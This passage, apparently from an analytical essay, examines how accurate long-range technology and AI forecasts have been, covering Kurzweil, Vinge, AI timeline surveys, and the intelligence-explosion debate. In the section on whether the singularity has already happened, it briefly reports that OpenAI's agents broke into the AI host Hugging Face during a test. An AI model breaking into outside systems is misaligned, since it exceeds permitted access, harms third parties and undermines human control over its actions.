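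Albright found the same advantage for computing in forecasts made thirty years earlier, and Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots, so three groups with different forecasts and different rules agree. Albright suggested that people in 1967 could already see computers becoming cheaper and more capable, and that forecasters only had to assume this would continue. Fye and colleagues could not explain the pattern from their data, and Kott and Perconti think the reasons are far from obvious. Albright's explanation fits the evidence from cost trends, but nobody has checked whether forecasts do better in any field with a steady trend.

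Fye and colleagues also compared forecasting methods and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Quantitative methods were the most accurate under the study's timing rule, while experts forecast the largest number of events that actually happened. However, forecasters usually choose a quantitative method when they have good data, so part of its advantage may come from easier questions.

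### Two readings of the futurists

People who look at similar forecasting records disagree about whether those records are good. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, and warned against selecting only those who became famous for being right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this bias in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He did not pick them for their accuracy, since they were famous for their stories.

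At his request, Arb Research collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and graded the predictions in it. For predictions that reached at least thirty years ahead, the results were:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous ones | Share correct among "difficult" predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
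| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's really bad. He thinks the three writers put very little effort into their predictions, whereas people who forecast advanced AI today survey researchers, weigh counterarguments and state probabilities. He would therefore expect today's forecasters to do better. He thinks that even if they only matched Asimov, people should take seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history.

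These percentages are uncertain because they depend on how the predictions are graded. If the ambiguous predictions count as failures, the three writers' success rates fall to 35%, 40% and 28%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Graders also disagree about what a prediction meant. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. The grader marked this wrong, assuming that he meant mass space travel, and a commenter objected when Karnofsky posted the essay on the forum LessWrong. If Heinlein meant any human spaceflight, his prediction came true within twelve years.

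The difficulty ratings are also questionable, because Arb's graders had to guess decades later how far a prediction had departed from the views of its time. Asimov and Clarke both did better on the "difficult" predictions than on their predictions overall. This may be chance, since the numbers are small, but one would expect them to do worse if the ratings measured difficulty well.

Karnofsky's critics think futurists have a bad record. They point to well-known futurists who applied one big idea, such as endless exponential growth, to fields they barely understood and seldom examined their past mistakes. The people who predicted well tended to know one industry in detail and learn from their errors. The critics argue that extra effort will not help today's forecasters much if they use the methods that failed before. The evidence about the successful forecasters is weaker, however, because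 anyone who picks them from memory already knows they were right.

Karnofsky also reads Kahn and Wiener's result more favorably than Muehlhauser does. He accepts that they were overconfident, but he thinks that forecasters often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, and that this is separate from how certain they sounded. The distinction is sound, but whether 45% is respectable depends on what people could have known without the forecaster, and neither Karnofsky nor his critics have that baseline. Getting nearly half of his predictions right was a considerable achievement for Asimov if informed people in 1964 would have given them a 10% chance, but he added nothing if they would have said 50%.

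### Forecasts that came due in 2022

Tetlock's study of world politics is much smaller, but it includes probabilities and baselines. Tetlock and colleagues asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about nuclear proliferation, and also asked the 1997 group about borders. The forecasters gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The study counted forecasters as experts on a subject if they had studied it professionally. Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group were experts on proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group were experts on borders.

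The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and could only choose multiples of 10%, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. Tetlock and his colleagues had never made these questions a priority, because few people expected forecasters to show any skill 25 years ahead.

The Brier scores were as follows:

| Question | Years ahead | Always predict no change | Always predict the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
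|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057 across the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts. Both groups beat even the base rate at 10 and 25 years. At five years there was little room to improve on it, because almost nothing changed.

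Tetlock and colleagues found that the proliferation experts' main advantage was in telling likely cases from unlikely ones. They measured this on a discrimination scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experts' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the non-experts' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When the experts gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they had not simply predicted proliferation everywhere.

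Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. The experts' average Brier score over the three ranges was 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092. Discrimination fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for the forecasters as a whole. Treisman attributes the contrast between the results for borders and proliferation to causal regularity, but a sceptic could reply that if experts and non-experts are compared on enough subjects, one group will sometimes do better by chance.

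The forecasters' reasons are some evidence that their accuracy was not just luck. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and his colleagues judged from the pattern of forecasts that this reasoning was common among the experts but not the outsiders.

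The result still depends on very few events. The five proliferation questions that resolved as "yes" at 25 years concern only three countries, because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both 1988 and 1997. The tests by India and Pakistan were also hardly independent, since Pakistan's followed India's within weeks.

The experts deserve credit for foreseeing what happened in India and Pakistan in 1998, but their advantage over the non-experts comes largely from that one episode. On average, the experts gave India a 75% chance over 25 years and Pakistan 71%, while the non-experts gave them 54% and 51%. If an event with a forecast of 75% does not happen, its squared error is 0.5625 instead of 0.0625, an increase of 0.50. For a forecast of 54%, the increase is only 0.08. If neither country had tested, and nothing else had changed, the experts' 25-year score would have risen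 to about 0.08, roughly equal to the non-experts'.

Tetlock and his colleagues tested other hypothetical histories. If Iran had also become a nuclear power, the experts' advantage would have been slightly larger. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then become nuclear powers after Iran, the advantage would have been smaller.

These also differ from ordinary technology forecasts because they concern what governments will do with an existing technology rather than what engineers will invent. The bomb dates from 1945, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so the question about India was whether its leaders would openly build and test weapons. The study provides evidence that some people can predict such government decisions.

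Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years, a finding that may be useful for other subjects. A more elaborate method of combining forecasts, designed to use what different people knew, did better than a simple average at 5 and 10 years but slightly worse at 25. The researchers suggest that disagreement about the distant future may come mostly from random error, which averaging removes, and less from differences in what forecasters know.

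### Seven obstacles

Before Tetlock's 25-year results were available, Muehlhauser had looked for a large collection of varied long-range forecasts from which he could learn how accurate such forecasts tend to be. He considered all four retrospective studies of technology and health care and found that each had many of the same problems. He named seven obstacles, which the studies avoid to different degrees:

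| Obstacle | Who avoids it |
|---|---|
| The forecast is too vague to grade | Tetlock and colleagues, mostly; Kott and Perconti in part, by dropping the vaguest statements |
| The facts needed to check it are missing or unreliable | Tetlock and colleagues; Kott and Perconti for most statements |
| The forecaster gave no probability | Tetlock and colleagues |
| There is no baseline | Tetlock and colleagues; Fye and colleagues used one, but Muehlhauser finds it unconvincing |
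| The forecaster had little reason to be accurate | Nobody fully |
| Nobody can tell what made some forecasts better | Nobody |
| The forecasts differ from those people want to make now | Nobody fully; Kott and Perconti come closest for technology |

Even forecasts that look simple can be hard to check because they are vague or facts are missing. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. They might have meant a universal vaccine, a single vaccine against several diseases, or several vaccines that most people could get. A 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000 is much clearer, but researchers trying to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

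A success rate is weak evidence of a forecaster's judgement unless we also know the probabilities they assigned. Someone who gets half their predictions right has done well if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly if they gave each 90%. Kahn and Wiener at least gave some indication of their confidence. Kott and Perconti's sources sometimes discussed uncertainty at length, but the graders had to ignore those discussions.

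Incentives are harder to judge. Muehlhauser thinks that a definite plan to score forecasts probably encourages accuracy. Tetlock had such a plan, but he also promised his forecasters anonymity, so a bad score could not embarrass them. Most of the older forecasters had no reason to think that anyone would check their forecasts.

None of these studies was an experiment, so none of them settles what makes forecasts accurate. Tetlock's experts chose their own profession, so they may have differed from the non-experts in ways other than their knowledge of proliferation, such as how closely they followed the news from South Asia. To find out whether that knowledge made forecasts more accurate, researchers would have to give it to some forecasters at random, as in the checklist test that Tetlock and his colleagues propose.

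Muehlhauser's last obstacle was that his own organisation made a different kind of forecast. Its staff often wrote forecasts quickly, in imprecise terms and about events with no clear base rate, so he thought they might do worse than Tetlock's forecasters. But many of them had practised calibration and knew what Tetlock had learned. Muehlhauser commissioned a further study, focused on long-range forecasts, from the team behind Fye's. The researchers registered their plan in advance, but he found the results hard to learn from, for some of the same reasons.

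Anyone forecasting a singularity has a similar problem, because it would be unprecedented. The closest case in these studies is Tetlock's 1997 question about whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. On average, the proliferation experts gave this an 11% chance within 25 years and the non-experts 18%. No one did, so the experts scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06 over the 10-year and 25-year forecasts together. But whoever gives the lower probability always scores better when the event doesn't happen. If someone had used a nuclear weapon between 2007 and 2022, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.40 against 0.37.

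Tetlock and his colleagues had hoped that a good record over 25 years might show whose longer forecasts to trust. But the experts and non-experts gave similar chances of nuclear war in the hundred years to 2097 (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had done better did not narrow the estimate.

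## How the singularity literature's dated predictions have fared

Since 1950, people have been predicting the year human-level AI will arrive, and many of those years have passed. Researchers have collected these predictions and graded some of them. One researcher later found a serious mistake in another team's analysis.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, of what was then the Singularity Institute, searched the literature and collected 257 statements about the future of AI made between 1950 and 2012. Armstrong and Sotala found that 95 of them were predictions of when a machine of roughly human ability would arrive.

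These predictions took different forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster saw a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone had dated only a lesser or greater achievement, such as superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted. This makes the predictions easy to compare but discards the forecasters' uncertainty, so "between 2020 and 2080" and "2050" are both recorded as 2050.

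Gaps of fifty years between predicted dates were common, and seven predictions lay beyond 2100. Armstrong and colleagues later calculated that the rest had a standard deviation of about 26 years, and they saw no sign that forecasters were converging. We can infer large errors from these gaps even before AI arrives, because when two experts disagree by fifty years, at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more.

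Over a third of the predictions (34 of 95) said AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after they were written. A common explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important and late enough to spare them embarrassment. Armstrong and Sotala found the same clustering in the 15 predictions whose dates had passed, and they suspected that newer predictions had the same faults. But only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, so long forecasts had little chance of appearing among the failures.

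These 15 wrong forecasts are also less damning than 15 wrong forecasts about different inventions would be, because they all concern one event. Until it happens, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong.

The database is evidence against the popular "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2007. According to this law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes for readers of a book by Bostrom, reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how long they predicted AI would take to arrive.

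### A misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that the dates predicted by experts and non-experts clustered in much the same way. They had compared 62 predictions by supposed experts with 33 by other people. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column for expertise. Eight columns recorded how a forecaster had reached a prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread one of them, "expert authority", as meaning that the forecaster was an expert. They agreed that they had made this mistake.

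An AI researcher who relied on a model had therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts' opinions had counted as an expert. Good, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Grace found only about ten entries obviously in the wrong group, but considered another 30 doubtful for other reasons.

Armstrong then divided the forecasters into four groups, one of which consisted of researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad, human-like ability:

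| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. The differences also don't show which group is right. AGI researchers may know that success is close, or they may have chosen the field because they already believed it. The reading-group notes suggest that this kind of selection could shift a group's median date by up to a few decades.

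The faulty result went uncorrected for four years, and Armstrong and his colleagues repeated it in 2014. Sotala (2016) wrote in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Grace could spot the mistake because he and Armstrong had made their data freely available. This is a small example of cumulative research, since Grace used earlier data to discard an earlier result. But she did not have time to classify the forecasters properly and repeat the comparison, so the question about experts remained open.

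### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's record is a better test than the database because he made many dated predictions about different things. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Most of the early claims concern everyday computing rather than human-level AI, but they still test his method of extending exponential trends and judging how people will use the results.

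In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86%. He called predictions that came true a few years late "essentially correct", arguing that he had written about decades rather than single years.

Kurzweil often interpreted the wording of his predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true partly because people wore small music players as pins or on their sleeves. He also counted his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye, because the army used some and he had never said they would be common. He had a reason to be generous, because enterprises such as the Singularity University, which he co-founded, depended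 on the credibility of his vision, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

Armstrong and his colleagues recruited nine volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions independently. They split the predictions into 172 statements, gave each volunteer a randomly ordered list, and let a statement count as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments. They called 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify 11%. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the shares by about one percentage point. A second group of volunteers, who did not work blind or in random order, called 57% false or weakly false.

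In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. His predictions about virtual reality hurt his record the most. He had expected ordinary phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people would think the caller was in the room.

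A much harsher figure comes from the blogger Luu, who graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% accurate.

| Predictions | Graders | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil himself | 86% | 2% |
| 172 for 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |
| Wikipedia's list | One blogger | 7% | Not given |

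The percentages are not directly comparable because the lists differ. How graders divide up a prediction also affects its score. Suppose a prediction makes three independent claims, each with a 60% chance of being true. Graders who score the claims separately will give it 60% on average, but graders who require all three to be true will pass it only about 22% of the time.

As with Kahn and Wiener's list, there was no baseline, so the 42% score could reflect foresight or common knowledge. Armstrong and his colleagues thought the score was impressive because many of the predictions were specific. One was that people would link unused computers over the internet into virtual supercomputers as powerful as a human brain.

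The graders may have biased the scores in either direction. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a forum post about the volunteers' results, argued that misunderstanding a prediction tends to lower Kurzweil's score, since most randomly chosen statements about the future are false. But charitable graders will accept vague statements that stricter ones reject. An easy check would be to give half the graders the opposite of each statement. If 42% accepted the originals and 70% accepted the opposites, some graders would be agreeing with whatever they read.

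*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) defends Kurzweil as right about the direction of change but too optimistic about its speed, and reports that many of his failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020. The volunteers in 2020 did not regrade the 2009 list, so this is an impression rather than a measurement. Grading his 2019 list again later could show how his timing is off. If he is always about ten years early, most of those predictions should come true by 2029. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, they should come true around 2039, because he made them twenty years ahead. The 2009 list cannot distinguish these explanations, because both fit a list that came true by 2019.

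Kurzweil's record also shows that a forecaster can have feedback and make little use of it. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded from his self-assessment that people should trust his model more than his judgement. In an example Luu gives, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this to happen by 2029, so the predicted date had become eighteen years later in fifteen years. He had based the first prediction on the claim that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year annually, but Luu found that the figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

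### Dates from hardware and Vinge's window

Kurzweil based his 2045 date for the singularity on a forecast of the price of computing. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, he estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy a computer that performs 10²⁶. The machines built each year would then have a billion times the computing capacity of all human brains combined.

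The same forecast implied that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023. Kurzweil's own data put the actual figure about a hundred times lower, at roughly 10¹⁴. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would then require about forty doublings in 22 years, or one every six and a half months. *Halfway to the Singularity* considers 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ much more likely. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil avoids numerical forecasts of this quantity but still expects people to merge with AI by 2045, a date he originally derived from this trend.

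Moravec made a similar argument with more modest numbers. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that matching a human brain would take ten trillion (10¹³) operations a second, and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both hardware forecasts did well. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of that speed for about $5 million, and the 2023 figure for $1,000 of computing is about ten times Moravec's estimate.

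But nobody in 2003 had a program that could make such a machine think like a person. Either Moravec's estimate for the brain was too low or the programs were the harder part, and we can't tell which from the failure. A defender can always raise the estimate. Moravec later raised his own to 10¹⁴, and Kurzweil's is a thousand times the original. At one doubling every two years, a thousandfold increase delays the date by about twenty years. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, Moravec predicted the grind accurately but had not shown that grind was enough. His main forecast, that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, has a deadline of 2038.

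In *The coming technological singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Just over four years of that window remain. He did not say how surprised he would be, but suppose he gave 5% to dates before 2005, 5% to dates after 2030, and spread the other 90% evenly between them. He would then have started with a 95% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. If it has not happened by October 2026, the same beliefs now imply about 75%, so more than twenty years without success should have lowered his confidence without refuting his forecast.

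Vinge also wrote that within thirty years, people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. That deadline passed in 2023, but the claim is harder to grade because someone could say that the means existed by then and nobody had yet worked out how to use them. No observation in 2023 could have ruled that out.

### Whether it has already happened

The wording of these predictions became a practical problem in 2026 because some technology executives announced that the singularity had begun. Elon Musk said so in January, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar remark on a podcast later in the year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, replied that neither had defined the term and pointed out that Musk had earlier promised AGI by 2025.

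Marcus rejected the claim that the singularity has arrived under each of several definitions. If the singularity is the point at which people merge with machines through brain implants, as Kurzweil told *Time*, it has clearly not arrived. Another definition is the point beyond which nobody can see into the future. Marcus thinks people still can, but he offers no test of this.

Marcus argues more fully about a third definition, technological growth that accelerates beyond human control. He says people could still switch AI systems off and mainly refrain out of greed. One objection is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. Marcus answers that a person started the test, and that a physical firewall or the usual safeguards would have prevented the attack. His verdict depends on taking "beyond control" to mean that people cannot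 stop the technology. If it means only that people do not stop it, his remark about greed could be used as evidence that growth is already beyond human control.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine allows a more exact test, because the machine must far surpass even the cleverest person at "all" intellectual activities. Marcus lists ten tasks from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage and says that current AI can do at most two. By that count, the machine does not exist. The count is Marcus's own, and he has a stake in the bet, but it hardly matters whether the right number is two or nine, because a machine fails the definition if the cleverest person still matches it at even one intellectual activity. "Some" would have made the test too weak, since pocket calculators would have met it decades ago. With "most", people would have to agree on a list of intellectual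 activities and how to weight them, and the executives and their critics could both claim to be right.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on only one of the activities his definition requires, designing machines. A system could fail eight of Marcus's ten tasks and still design a better successor. Even if Marcus is right that nobody has built an ultraintelligent machine, that doesn't show that no explosion has begun. To show that, he would need evidence about how much AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

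Marcus also points to companies that are rehiring people after cutting jobs in favour of AI. This counts against the claim that AI can already replace most workers at a reasonable cost, but a company might rehire for other reasons, such as growing demand. His own forecast is that superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade. The forecast has a rough deadline, but he gives no probability, and readers would have to agree on what counts as superintelligence before they could test it.

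### When the average date moves

Surveys avoid relying on a few famous forecasters, and their results have changed quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast, from October 2023, was a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey in 2022, the 50% date was 2060. AI Impacts, the group behind these surveys, collected responses in December 2024 that put it at 2042.

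The wording of the question matters more than any of these changes. When Grace and her colleagues asked about machines taking over every occupation, instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though the two questions describe nearly the same situation, since occupations are made up of tasks. Robin Hanson instead asked researchers how far their part of the field had come in the past twenty years, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* calculates that their answers imply a wait of about 200 years.

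*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. This could make every predicted date too early, but it would explain why the dates changed only if the type of person who responds also changed. That is possible, because most of the 2023 respondents had not taken part in 2022.

On Metaculus, a website where people submit and revise forecasts, the median date in late July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question also requires the system to assemble a model car, so limits in robotics could delay a "yes" however well the system reasons. Forecasters had put the second date decades away in 2020, but by early 2025 they had moved it to the early 2030s, where it has stayed.

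An earlier predicted date could mean that forecasters have learned something or only that the mood has changed. The clearest sign of drift is that the expected wait stays the same as the years pass. In the database of public predictions, people writing before 2000 and people writing afterwards expected similar waits. An honest forecaster can also keep predicting the same wait, as in the earlier example of a 3% annual chance, but only by believing that decades of research have brought AI no closer.

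In the surveys, by contrast, the expected wait fell from 38 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. Without any news, it should have shrunk by about one year annually. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the obvious candidate for what changed researchers' minds between the first two surveys. They may have learned from it that AI was further along than they had thought, or they may have overreacted to one impressive product.

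One way to detect overreaction is to follow each person's probability that AI will arrive by a fixed date, such as 2040. A consistent forecaster who says 50% today cannot also expect to say 60% next year, because they should already believe whatever they expect to learn. If p₀ is today's probability and p₁ is next year's, the average of p₁ must equal p₀. It follows that

average of (p₁ − p₀)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − average of p₁(1 − p₁)

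The left side measures how much the forecaster moves, and the right side measures how much uncertainty the news removes. Someone who goes from 50% to 70% and back, twice, has made four moves with a squared size of 0.04 each, or 0.16 in total. That person is exactly as uncertain as before. One person might do this by bad luck, but if hundreds of forecasters did it about many separate events, they would be reacting to noise. If they moved too little, they would be ignoring evidence. Forecasts about AI alone would be a weaker test, because the same news moves everyone at once.

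This test requires the same people to answer repeatedly, and the Forecasting Research Institute has set up a panel of experts who do. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also ties their views to a measured quantity, the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. When the survey began in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. The corresponding median year was 2028 for "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions, and 2037 for the public.

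The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 can be checked within three months, but they cannot show which group has the better view of the 2030s, because all three medians lie between 3 and 3.5 hours. The eight-hour question will separate the groups. If AI has not reached that level by the end of 2030, both the experts and the superforecasters will have expected it too soon.

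## Whether work on the intelligence explosion has built on itself

People have argued about Good's case for an intelligence explosion since 1965, so it can be used to test whether the research is cumulative. If it is, each writer should have used, corrected or discarded what earlier ones said. This is a fairer test than researchers' dates for advanced AI, which have changed a great deal without showing whether researchers understand the process behind them any better.

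### From Good to returns on reinvestment

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, but he did not estimate how much better each machine would be than the last or how long it would take to build, so critics had no estimates to test.

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used supply and demand for investment to model world economic growth since 10,000 BC. The model has a familiar slow mode, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth does. He expected a switch to the fast mode in about 150 years.

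Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog, and their posts were collected in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to make better tools until it can take over whole industries. He compared it with the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and wanted his staff to build tools that would make them better at building tools. The laboratory produced important inventions but never came close to taking over an industry. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools didn't change his staff's brains, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would improve its ability to make further improvements.

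Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but they also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Hanson wanted to rely on economic ideas that had already worked in many other cases. Yudkowsky thought those cases were a poor guide, because human intelligence had hardly changed in any of them. Neither persuaded the other, and they did not find a quantity for which they predicted different values.

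In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the key issue as *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He suggested that each side write down its curve of returns and say which curves history had already ruled out. He did not settle on a curve, but he turned a dispute about analogies into a question that data could in principle answer.

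Some later exchanges added much less. In 2017 François Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion partly by citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which, like Edmonds's argument, concerns average performance over all possible problems. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that the real world is far more orderly than a random possible one. He gave the example that human brains work on the Moon because it has so much in common with the Earth.

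### Nordhaus's tests

Economists approached the question through growth theory. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked whether cheaper computing could make economic growth accelerate sharply. His answer depends on how easily computing can replace conventional inputs such as labour. If it replaces them easily, the economy can shift production increasingly to computing and growth speeds up; otherwise, the scarce inputs hold growth back however cheap computing becomes.

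Nordhaus then worked out what statistics should show if a singularity were approaching. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six of his tests:

| Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising, but would need about a century |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Outside computing, prices were falling slowly |
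| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
| Information technology comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would need over a century |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Only the tests of capital's share and information technology's share supported the idea of a coming singularity, and even by those tests it was more than a century away. A commenter on the same post counted seven tests and scored the other five as failures.

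The tests are useful because anyone can repeat them as new statistics appear. Nordhaus published his final version in 2021, before ChatGPT, so his results are of little use for judging the present. The tests would also miss an explosion in its early stages if AI first accelerated research inside a few companies and only later affected wages and productivity.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

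Thorstad returned from the economy to the machines. He gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence will grow as fast as the singularity hypothesis requires:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (after inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one.
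- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, it can become at most ten times faster.
- Physical limits will intervene. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

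He then applies these objections to two defences of the hypothesis. He rejects Chalmers's use of Turing to support the proportionality thesis, arguing that one example from the beginning of a field, when the easiest discoveries are still available, can't show that high returns will last. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

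Bostrom defends the intelligence explosion with an explicit model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. To get an explosion, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and he cites Moore's law as a case of steady improvement from roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort actually rose eighteen-fold.

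*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defends the singularity hypothesis with philosophical and empirical arguments. It takes the hypothesis to be that technology will progress rapidly after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. Thorstad attacked a different claim, that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, so a successful defence of the first would not refute him.

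Thorstad's first objection is about who has to supply the evidence, not how fast AI will improve. His other objections identify the direction of effects on growth without estimating their size. Ideas can become harder to find while AI becomes better at finding them, and the outcome depends on which happens faster.

### When growth accelerates

Economists have an equation for this contest, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from it in their analysis of AI:

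dA/dt ∝ L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and it is usually less than 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is zero, the same labour always produces the same percentage improvement.

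Now suppose that AI does the research, so L is proportional to A. Software that is twice as efficient, for instance, lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with A gives:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β exceeds 1.

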